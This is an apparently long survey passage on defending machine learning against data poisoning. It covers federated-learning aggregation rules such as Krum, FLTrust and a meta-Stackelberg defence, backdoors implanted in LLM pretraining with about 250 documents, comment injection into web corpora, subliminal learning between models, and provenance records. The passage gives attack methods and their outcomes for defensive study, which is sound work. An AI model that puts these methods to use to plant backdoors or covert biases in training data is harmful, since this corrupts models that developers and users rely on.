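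IBM's calibrated threshold, one standard deviation above the mean, would be 1 here and would lose only 3.59 points, but that is a coincidence of the numbers. With one attacker instead of two, the best threshold rises to 1.66. With four, it falls to 0, and the defender should remove every source that appears to do any harm, even if half the honest ones are lost. The best threshold is also 0 with two attackers if honest sources largely duplicate one another, so that removing one loses just 0.2 points. A rule based only on how much clean measurements vary does not account for the number of attackers or the duplication among honest sources.

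Ou and Samavi's idea of a random filter also works here. Suppose the defender tosses a coin after the data arrives to choose a threshold of 1 or 2. Harm just below 1 always gets through, and harm just below 2 gets through half the time, so an attacker can expect to do about 1 point of harm either way. The two attackers together do 2 points of harm, and losing honest sources adds an average of 0.91, for a total loss of 2.91, compared with 3.55 for the best fixed threshold. Drawing from a whole range of thresholds could reduce the expected loss to about 2.3, though the defender would occasionally let in very harmful data.

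The example simplifies the problem by assuming that the defender knows the number of attackers, that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each source, and that attackers want only to lower general accuracy. It also ignores collusion between sources.

The example simplifies by assuming that attackers know exactly what harm the defender will measure, while measurements of honest sources vary by chance. If measurements of the attackers' harm vary as much as those of honest sources, an attacker who aims just below the threshold will be caught about half the time. The best fixed threshold then rises to about 1.6, and the expected loss falls to about 2.2 points. To use such a calculation, a defender would therefore have to measure how much the test results vary for poisoned sources as well as for clean ones.

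## A Stackelberg defence for federated learning

In federated learning, the defender has to judge whole sources because it never sees their data. Many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model while keeping their data to themselves. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each client trains it a little further on its own data and sends back an update, a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, applies them to the model and starts the next round. Google trains the next-word predictions of its Gboard keyboard this way.

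In federated learning, the client's identity is the provenance signature, and its update takes the place of the segment. The server can't compare an update with the data behind it, so an attacker can train on poisoned data or invent an update. The standard rule, FedAvg, averages the updates and gives more weight to clients with more data. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can force any result when updates are averaged. For example, if nine honest clients each send a change of +1 for some parameter and the attacker wants an unweighted average of −5, the attacker sends −59.

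### Krum, which needs no trusted data

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which picks the one update that is closest to its neighbours. If at most f of n clients are malicious, client i has the score

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²,

where Vᵢ is the client's update and the sum covers only the n − f − 2 updates closest to it. The server applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. The rule requires 2f + 2 < n.

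Suppose five honest clients send 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for one parameter, and two attackers send 55 and 10. The average of all seven is 10, so a rule that chose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others would choose the second attacker's. Krum sums the squared distances to only the three nearest neighbours of each update. The 10 scores about 232, and Krum chooses the 1.1, which has the lowest score, 0.09.

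The proof assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, centred on the true gradient (the direction and rate at which the model's loss changes fastest). They must also vary little. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the formula requires an honest update's typical distance from the true gradient to be less than about 1/36 of the gradient's length. Clients can reduce this variation by using more data for each update, but reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data.

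The server also has to know f, or guess it. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) studies the effects of guessing. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for clients that may behave in any way at all.)

### FLTrust, which uses a small trusted set

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small trusted set, typically 100 examples, and compute its own update g₀ from it. The server gives client i, whose update is gᵢ, the trust score

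TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)).

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes a weighted average:

g = Σ TSᵢ (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ.

If three clients have cosines of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5, their weights are two thirds, one third and zero. Because of the rescaling, an attacker gains nothing by sending an enormous update.

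Cao and colleagues tested both rules with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each model misclassified. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would misclassify about 90% of the images.

| Attack | FedAvg | Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 54 | 18 |
| Designed against Krum | 24 | 90 | 18 |
| Designed against trimmed averages | 81 | 51 | 20 |
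| Designed against FLTrust | 90 | 58 | 20 |

Krum does badly even without an attack, probably because it uses only one client's update per round. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) proves that, even with no malicious updates, Krum can be infinitely worse than the best possible approximation to the geometric median, a kind of central point. The best possible error in the proof's example is zero, so even a small error counts as infinitely worse.

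The FLTrust experiments include a comparison missing from IBM's, with a model trained on the trusted data alone. On MNIST, a server that trained only on its 100 trusted images misclassified 21% of test images, while FLTrust, which also used updates from the untrusted clients, misclassified 5%.

### Attacks that plan over many rounds

The attack designed against FLTrust is meant to do as much damage as possible in each round, but more recent attackers plan more than one round ahead. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) finds that the effects of earlier attacks partly cancel out from one round to the next. The attack it proposes pushes the model consistently across rounds, and substantially raises the error rate without knowledge of the defence or of honest clients' data.

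Other attackers use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its strategy by trial and error to earn the highest total reward. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Stackelberg Game* that such an attack easily defeats Krum.

FLTrust's record against backdoors is mixed. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the backdoor worked on at most 3% of the targeted inputs, while a simple backdoor attack by five of 100 clients succeeded every time in tests by Li and colleagues. The two groups used different models and targeted different inputs, but Li and colleagues don't explain the difference in results.

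### The defence as a game

Pan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, proposed a defence that expects attackers to adapt, and Li and colleagues developed it further. They model training as a game with these parts:

- The state is the current shared model.
- The defender's action is a way of combining the updates, plus a "post-training defence" that cleans up the model afterwards.
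- The attacker's action is the set of updates that all the malicious clients send.
- The next state is the model after the server applies the combined update.
- The defender's reward is higher when the cleaned-up model has a lower loss on the clients' data. The attacker's reward depends on the aim, which may be a high loss, a working backdoor or both.

This is a Markov game because the next state depends only on the current state and the two actions. It is also Bayesian because the defender doesn't know the attacker's type, which includes its aim, its method and settings such as the trigger. Pan and colleagues specify that the attacker can see which clients are malicious but the server can't.

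In the experiments, the defender's action consists of three numbers: the maximum length of an update, the share of extreme values to trim for each parameter, and the strength of the post-training defence, which either limits the signals inside the trained network or removes suspicious neurons. The defender's policy is a neural network that chooses these numbers, so it sets the filter strength again in every round.

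The defender leads by committing to a policy, and each type of attacker plays a best response. In the standard solution, a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender does the following:

choose θ to maximise the average over ξ of J_D(θ, φ*, ξ), where φ* maximises J_A(θ, φ, ξ).

Here θ is the defender's policy, φ is the attacker's, ξ is the attacker's type, and J_D and J_A are the two sides' expected total rewards. This policy is a compromise between all the types and stays the same whichever one appears. In a *meta-Stackelberg equilibrium*, the defender replaces θ with

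θ + η∇J_D(τ),

which is the policy after a small improvement based on τ, the play observed so far (η sets the size of the step). The leader therefore commits to a starting policy and a rule for adjusting it, and attackers respond to the adjusted policy.

For example, suppose the best filter strength is 2 against one type of attacker and 8 against another, and both types are equally likely. Suppose also that the loss is the squared distance from the best strength. A defender with a fixed policy would choose 5 and have a loss of 9 against either type. If the adjustment moves the defender two thirds of the way to the best strength, the loss falls to 1.

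### Rehearsing against simulated attackers

The server can't solve this game while real training is under way, so it rehearses beforehand:

1. Start with a small set of clean images and use an image-generating model to produce many more. Set up a simulated system of 10 clients with them.
2. Draw 10 attacks from a list of possible types.
3. For each attack, adjust the defender's policy to it, then train the attacker against the adjusted policy.
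4. Move the starting policy towards whatever worked best on average against the trained attackers. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a hundred times.
5. When real training begins, use the resulting policy and keep adjusting it for the first 50 rounds on MNIST or 100 on CIFAR-10.

In step 5, the server can't measure the loss on clients' data, so it estimates its reward from the artificial images and simulated triggers.

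Both stages are necessary. Li and colleagues tested each one alone against IPM, a simple attack that pushes the combined update in the wrong direction. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 12.8% with the rehearsed policy and no adjustment, and 37.6% with adjustment from a random starting policy. FedAvg reached 70.8% without any attack.

### What the convergence theorem promises

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm comes within ε of a first-order equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², each using a number of simulated runs proportional to 1/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore takes about 64 times as many runs in total. At a first-order equilibrium, neither side can gain much by changing its policy slightly. This condition is necessary for a true equilibrium but not sufficient, since a very different policy might still be better.

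The theorem shows that the rehearsal converges under several assumptions, but it doesn't bound the damage an attacker can do. One assumption is that the defender loses in proportion to what the attacker gains. This doesn't fit a backdoor attacker, who usually wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, just as the defender does. Another, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, implies that a player who can still improve always has a clear slope to follow. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this condition lacks a theoretical justification here, and rely on earlier experiments that support it. The theorem also covers a version of the algorithm that uses second derivatives, while the experiments use Reptile, an approximation that needs less computation.

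### The experiments

Li and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. The attacker controlled five clients in the simple backdoor attack (BFL) and 20 in an attack that splits the trigger between clients (DBA). For attacks on overall accuracy, the main text gives 10 malicious clients and the appendix gives 20.

The largest comparison tested meta-RL, a simpler version of the defence that trains only against attacks that don't respond to it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds, then the backdoor's success rate, both as percentages. NeuroClip is one of the post-training defences, and LMP is an attack on overall accuracy.

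| Attack | FLTrust | FLTrust and NeuroClip | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 / 10.7 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 70.5 / 10.0 |
| IPM | 68.3 / 10.5 | 66.6 / 9.7 | 68.6 / 6.4 |
| BFL | 71.5 / 100 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 71.1 / 1.4 |
| DBA | 70.1 / 80.5 | 66.2 / 99.5 | 67.0 / 28.4 |
| IPM and BFL | 69.1 / 100 | 68.2 / 2.7 | 69.5 / 0.3 |
| LMP and DBA | 70.1 / 76.2 | 60.3 / 84.2 | 69.3 / 21.4 |

Meta-RL lost little accuracy and was much better at stopping the split-trigger attack. But it had been trained against all four of these attacks, so the test measures how well it handles familiar threats. FLTrust with NeuroClip, one of the rival defences, has the same accuracy and backdoor rate under BFL as with no attack, to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

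The full Stackelberg version is trained in advance against attackers that learn. The next table gives backdoor success rates on MNIST after 250 rounds. CRFL is a defence that limits the size of updates and adds noise.

| Backdoor attack | Krum | CRFL | Meta-Stackelberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFL | 82.6% | 42.5% | 0.9% |
| DBA | 43.9% | 21.5% | 22.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 89.9% | 21.0% |

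The defence has a large advantage over the adaptive attacker, but a backdoor that works a fifth of the time is still a serious problem. When a learning attacker tried to lower overall accuracy, the defence kept accuracy on MNIST at 86.5%, compared with 90.2% for FedAvg without an attack.

Li and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks that the defence had not rehearsed against, and it did slightly better, at 86.9% and 87.2%. They call this interesting, but one of the two was a restricted form of the attack used in rehearsal, with one number to adjust instead of three, so it should do less damage. They also fixed the random seeds in nearly all the experiments and give no measure of the spread, so differences this small may be due to chance.

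### Data and computation

The defence needs clean data that resemble the clients' data. Under the IPM attack on MNIST, the Stackelberg version reached 89.5% accuracy with 100 clean images and 85.5% with 60. With 20 images, which happened to include no examples of two digits, it reached 69.0%.

It isn't clear where these images would come from. The main text assumes that the server has a random sample of all clients' data. The appendix instead describes 200 images that the server reconstructs from clients' updates during the first 20 rounds. In that case, the server couldn't finish its rehearsal before real training began, and some of its "clean" images might come from malicious clients.

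Rehearsal also takes far more computation than FLTrust, which adds only one extra update per round. For MNIST, rehearsal simulates 200,000 rounds (100 repetitions of 10 attacks, with 200 rounds per attack), compared with 500 rounds of real training. For CIFAR-10, it simulates 500,000. Li and colleagues ran everything on a machine with one 16 GB graphics processor but don't report how long it took. They expect the later adjustments to fit into the time a server spends waiting for clients, which can be up to ten minutes per round. They leave language models and other large generative models for future work.

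### Attacks unlike the simulated ones

Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far the defence's performance against a new attack can differ from its average in rehearsal. The bound depends on the total variation distance between the attacks, which is 1 if an observer could always tell from a full record of play which attack was used. At that value the bound equals the range of possible rewards, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is probably of little use in practice, because runs last hundreds of rounds, which makes even fairly similar attacks easy to tell apart.

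In backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, when the server didn't know the trigger and simulated attacks with artificial ones, the real backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training. When the server knew the trigger but not the target label, the defence was unstable because it sometimes guarded the wrong label.

The server adjusts its policy only during the first 50 or 100 rounds, so malicious clients could behave harmlessly or imitate a different attacker during those rounds, then switch to their real attack. Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

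### Honest clients with unusual data

A hospital that treats a rare disease will send updates unlike everyone else's, so Krum will almost never choose them. FLTrust will give them little weight if the trusted set contains no cases of the disease, and the meta-Stackelberg defence may trim the values that make them useful.

The clearest evidence comes from a dataset in which the clients are real people. Thirty smartphone users supplied motion data for recognising activities such as walking and sitting. With no attack, Cao and colleagues found error rates of 3% for FedAvg, 4% for FLTrust and 12% for Krum. *Fixing by Mixing*, a theoretical paper on clients whose data differ, helps to explain Krum's result. For a slightly modified Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) limits the squared error to

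6(1 + f/(n − 2f))

times the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the multiplier is 8. The more honest clients differ, the weaker the guarantee becomes, as in the theory of learning from untrusted batches.

Li and colleagues varied how much clients' data differed and reported that their method beat Krum at every level they tried. But they assigned images to clients by a formula, which probably produces fewer odd cases than real hospitals would.

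### Newer games with clients

Some recent work tries to change clients' incentives rather than improve how their updates are filtered. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) combines a lightweight verification step with incentives meant to make honest participation the better choice for clients. It reports high accuracy on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images with half the clients malicious, where FedAvg failed and Krum performed poorly or failed. The comparison with Krum is a little unfair, because Krum's guarantee doesn't apply when half the clients are malicious. Incentives should work best on clients who cheat for gain, because an attacker who wants to sabotage the model may willingly accept the loss.

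*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) examines whether a defence is worth running. The attacker decides whether to attack and the defender decides whether to protect the system, both at the same time. The defender's payoff is the reduction in the attack's success rate minus a penalty for running the defence. If an attack is certain and protection would cut its success rate from 60% to 10%, protection is worthwhile only if the penalty is equivalent to less than 50 percentage points. The model leaves out ordinary accuracy because the defence hardly changed it in the paper's tests.

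### Privacy against inspection

All the filters above require the server to examine each client's update, but updates can reveal private data. One version of the meta-Stackelberg defence deliberately uses this leakage. The server reconstructs images from the updates to improve its simulation, then blurs them to protect the clients. This reconstruction may be hard to justify to people who joined because their data would stay on their phones.

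Secure aggregation prevents such reconstruction by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. For example, two clients with updates of 3 and 5 could agree on a secret number, 40. One adds it and sends 43, the other subtracts it and sends −35, and the server gets the total of 8 without learning either update. But this also hides poisoned updates, and without the individual updates the server can't compute FLTrust's cosines or trim extreme values.

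Krum needs only the distances between updates, so a protocol could in principle reveal only those. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) proposes a form of secure aggregation meant to withstand malicious clients, and describes Krum as a rule for the server to use. However, Krum's output is itself a privacy problem because it is one client's complete update, which anyone can recover by comparing the old model with the new one.

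Clients can also protect their privacy by adding random noise to their updates, but this conflicts with Krum's requirement that honest updates vary very little. The noise accumulates across parameters, so in a model with a million of them, noise of 0.001 on each moves the whole update by a distance of about 1. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) restates Krum's requirement for private training.

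Voting avoids some of the conflict. FLCert, described earlier, trains a separate model for each group of clients and never compares individual updates, so the server could use secure aggregation within each group. The groups would have to be fairly large, because in a group of two, either client could subtract its own update from the total and recover the other's. But larger groups mean fewer votes, which would protect against fewer malicious clients.

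## Data origin in language-model training

The operator of a federated server can at least tell which client sent each update. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus, most of which comes from websites where strangers can post. IBM's group designed its filter for a dozen devices, a model that trains quickly and an attack that lowers general accuracy. A web-scale corpus may have millions of sources, one training run can take weeks, and the attack may not affect general accuracy.

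### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Researchers used to describe the poison needed in pretraining as a percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. At that rate, poisoning a large model would take an impractical amount of text, so larger models seemed safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

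The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used the standard ratio of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and on twice the standard amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

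The poison was meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

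The same pattern appeared in their other tests. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and gave it a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

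These results concern simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's largest models. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The pretraining backdoors also did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, though Souly and colleagues cite other work in which backdoors persisted in larger models. The experiments therefore show how little poison can implant a backdoor, but not that the backdoor would still work in a finished product.

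### Why a percentage limit misleads

Suppose a developer could guarantee that at most 0.001% of its training tokens were poisoned. The poisoned documents in the main experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so this limit would allow about six of them per billion training tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents allowed by a 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
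| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The limit protects the smallest model, which even 100 poisoned documents failed to compromise, but it allows six times as many poisoned documents as the attack needs against the largest model. To protect every model equally, the developer would have to limit the number of poisoned documents.

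For an availability attack, it still makes sense to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a fraction ε of the tokens was corrupt. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly *C*εᵃ, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They prove that if the training loss changes smoothly with ε, *a* should normally be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. In their experiments, *a* was not a whole number. They hypothesize that this is due to rare but informative examples that a model learns only late in training.

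The poisoned share of the training data may also matter when the attacker wants to change an opinion the model expresses. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues trained models of five sizes on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. They kept the poisoned share fixed, so the largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, yet the bias before fine-tuning was about the same. One possible reason is that a larger corpus also contains more ordinary text about the two companies, which competes with the poison, whereas a trigger phrase that appears only in the poisoned text has no such competition.

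### What average scores miss

Fendley and colleagues list "clean performance", or how well the poisoned model still scores on ordinary inputs, as one of the standard measures of a poisoning attack. Souly and colleagues ran eight common benchmarks on a model with the German backdoor and on the original. The backdoored model scored higher on four, lower on three and the same on one, and no score differed by more than one percentage point.

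A test that compares models trained with and without the poisoned source on these benchmarks would keep that source. The theoretical guarantees for learning from untrusted sources don't help much either, because they limit the average error, and errors triggered by a phrase that ordinary users almost never type barely affect that average.

### The cost of retraining once per source

Even a source test that measured the right thing would be too expensive. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations. If a graphics processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, one training run takes about 14,000 processor-hours and costs about $28,000.

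The next table extends this to a filter that retrains once for each source, or once for each of 1,000 large groups of sources. The last row assumes ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens.

| Model | One run | 1,000 groups | One million sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | $60 | $60,000 | $60 million |
| 13 billion | $28,000 | $28 million | $28 billion |
| 130 billion | $2.8 million | $2.8 billion | $2.8 trillion |

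Testing a million sources on the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 160 years with 10,000 processors. The tests would also be useless for most sources, because removing a millionth of the data has no measurable effect.

IBM's shortcut of training on only 10 to 20 random segments plus the one under test doesn't solve this. If a million sources share 260 billion tokens, each has 260,000 on average, so 20 of them would provide about five million, which is far too few to train a useful language model.

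Retraining becomes more practical once the defender knows the trigger. The defender could remove half the sources, retrain, and check whether the backdoor remained. If it was gone, the poisoned source would be in the removed half. Repeating this about 20 times would narrow a million sources to one, for $560,000 at the price above. But this works only if one source supplied all the poison. If several sources together supplied 250 poisoned documents, removing some could leave too few for the backdoor to form, and the defender could wrongly clear the sources that remained. Tracing methods like the one developed by Shan and colleagues also start from a known failure, but they avoid full retraining.

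### Small proxy models

A defender could instead run the source tests on a small model and apply the results to the large one. By the estimate above, training the 600-million-parameter model takes less than 1/400 as much compute as training the one with 13 billion. Souly and colleagues found that similar numbers of poisoned documents backdoored both, so the small model could be a reasonable stand-in.

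An attack needs nearly as many poisoned documents against a small model as against a large one, so a defender who tests a source by training a small model can't shrink the corpus by random sampling alone. A random sample of 12 billion tokens out of 260 billion would include only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents, and the small model would probably look clean. The defender would have to include everything from the source under test and sample only the rest. An attacker who spread the documents evenly over ten sources would still pass, because each test would include all 25 from one source but only a small sample of the others.

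Graf and colleagues provide some evidence on how results change with model size, though they did not set out to test proxies. Their models ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias it had acquired in pretraining, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. A defender who tests on a small proxy could therefore overestimate how much of this kind of poison remains in the finished model. But Souly and colleagues cite contrary evidence from large models that kept their backdoors, so a defender can't simply correct for size.

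### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate what would happen if the developer removed some data and retrained, without doing so. Let f be a quantity the defender cares about, such as the loss on a trusted set. If a group of m examples were removed from a training set of n, the estimated change in f would be

(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹(∇ℓ₁ + … + ∇ℓₘ),

where ∇ℓᵢ is the direction in the model's parameters that most increases the loss on example i, ∇f is the same for f, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive result means that the group was keeping the loss down. A negative one means that the model would do better without it.

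H is far too large to invert exactly, but by 2023 researchers at Anthropic had applied an approximation to models with up to 50 billion parameters, according to *TiKMiX* (2025). Scoring every example in a pretraining corpus this way still takes too much computation, so *TiKMiX* adds up the gradients of a whole domain of data and calculates one score for the group, which takes relatively little. This comes close to IBM's segment test without the retraining, but it was designed to choose a good mixture of data and has not been tested for finding poison.

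Like IBM's filter, the method can miss a backdoor if f measures average performance, and it can accept a source whose clean data outweigh its poisoned data. The estimate also adds up the effects of separate examples without accounting for interactions between them, so it is likely to miss sources that mask each other's effects.

Other recent methods have similar limits as defences. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) selects among groups of 128 to 10,240 examples using reference sets of just 128, which are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) needs no reference set and instead uses saved copies of the model to estimate how far each example moved the parameters towards their final values. But if the final model is poisoned, the poisoned examples helped move the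 parameters to those values, so a high score doesn't distinguish them from useful text.

An influence score is also weak grounds for blaming anyone. *DataDignity* (2026) ranks the documents that may support a model's answer, but warns that a high rank does not prove that the document caused the answer.

### Allowlists and limits on each source

A developer could avoid testing most sources by accepting data only from an approved list. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, shows that selection by origin can work at large scale. Its task datasets had to have an open licence, original sources in the recognised public domain and no model-generated text. These criteria address licensing, however, and don't establish that the text is free of poison.

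*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) measured the effect of blocking sites where users post their own material, in a system that looks up web pages to write reports rather than in training. Over 176 queries, the average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585. According to the paper, neither measure is very sensitive to the choice of sources. Blocking also removes genuine expertise, and it misses hacked sites and any publicly writable site that isn't on the blocklist.

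The larger difficulty is that a web address identifies a page's publisher, who may not have written everything on it. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They simulated how pages with injected comments would be collected and filtered, and estimated that such comments could reach the training data through 0.13% of the archive's pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus. If a developer treats each domain as a source, a stranger's comment on a newspaper article belongs to the same segment as the article.

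A limit on how much any one source may contribute would at least stop an attacker from carrying out the whole attack through one website. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, holding every source to that amount would require a limit of 0.000065% per source and at least 1.5 million sources. The limit would cut Wikipedia to 168,000 tokens, while an attacker with three cheap domains could still supply 250 documents. A more sensible rule might cap each unvetted source at a fixed number of documents and exempt sources the developer has checked. None of the papers discussed here tests such limits.

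### Model-generated data that look clean

Developers also train models on text and scores produced by other models, and the origin of these data can matter even when their content appears harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported an effect called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines. The experimenters told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

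Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In these cases the student started from the same base model as the teacher. They found no transfer between models that started from independent parameters. Their explanation was that, under suitable conditions, a student that learns to imitate any output of a teacher with the same starting parameters also becomes more like the teacher in unrelated ways.

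Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found some in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They repeated the number experiment with small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and varied what teacher and student had in common. The table shows how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the typical rise in the animal's probability among those students.

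| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
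| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student share a base model, but it can occur when they don't, so a developer can't rule it out by choosing a teacher from another family.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and that it disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the wording of the instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when there were no instructions, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they fine-tuned a whole model, but it had only 160 million parameters. The effect is real in both papers, though Nief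 and colleagues seem justified in calling it fragile.

Another experiment by Tang and colleagues helps explain why inspecting the content may fail. They replaced every number in a set of sequences with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher used each number, which removed any pattern within a sequence. These artificial sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. The signal can therefore lie partly in frequencies across thousands of examples, with nothing suspicious in any one of them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes subliminal learning as one of several kinds of "covert influence", in which people and language models reading the data find at most a slight trace of the bias. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that also process images, and finds that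 it grows with the amount of teacher data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report that some deliberate poisoning survives defences that filter or rewrite the data, and that its success depended on the poison's share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples.

If the developer has recorded which model produced each example, each model's output forms a segment. If someone later finds that a model was compromised, the developer can remove its whole segment without having to recognise the harmful examples. The record should also include models that only grade text. Tang and colleagues transferred preferences from a teacher to a student even though the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each next token, so a record of who wrote each text would have omitted the teacher. A few hundred texts, each reused many times,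 produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

### What developers record and check

Records of this kind are rare. According to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of provenance in language models, developers do not fully disclose their data and training processes because they fear losing know-how and harming their business. Outsiders therefore can't tell how thoroughly developers record the origin of their data, or whether they test it by source. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative that found licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose current version covers work up to May 2026, still lists provenance and traceability as a direction for future research.

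Open models make it easier to see how training data is chosen. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) credits OLMo's developers with documenting their corpus, filters and training settings in considerable detail. The Dolma 3 filters that Graf and colleagues reproduced block listed web addresses and check documents for length, repetition, language and writing quality. A separate step removes duplicates. Only the list of blocked addresses concerns where the data came from. The quality filters did little to separate injected comments from genuine ones. Of the pages with genuine comments, 7.2% passed all the filters, compared with 5.5% of the pages with injected comments.

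Documentation elsewhere can be much thinner. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial purchasing, is unusually explicit about what is missing. The model's corpus has about 100 billion tokens. For the 60 billion in the general part, the paper lists even the names and versions of the original datasets as unavailable. For the 25 billion from the open web, the missing information includes the collection cut-off date, the filter thresholds and the deduplication method. If one of the original datasets were found to be poisoned, the developers might be unable to tell whether their model had been trained on the poisoned data.

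Reusing datasets makes provenance records longer and harder to keep. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model built largely on datasets that other groups had collected and filtered, along with machine-translated and synthetic German text. Its developers promise to publish exactly how much data came from each source. That would be an improvement, but if "source" means a dataset such as Dolma 3, investigators won't be able to use this information to trace text to a particular website or to the person who left a comment there.

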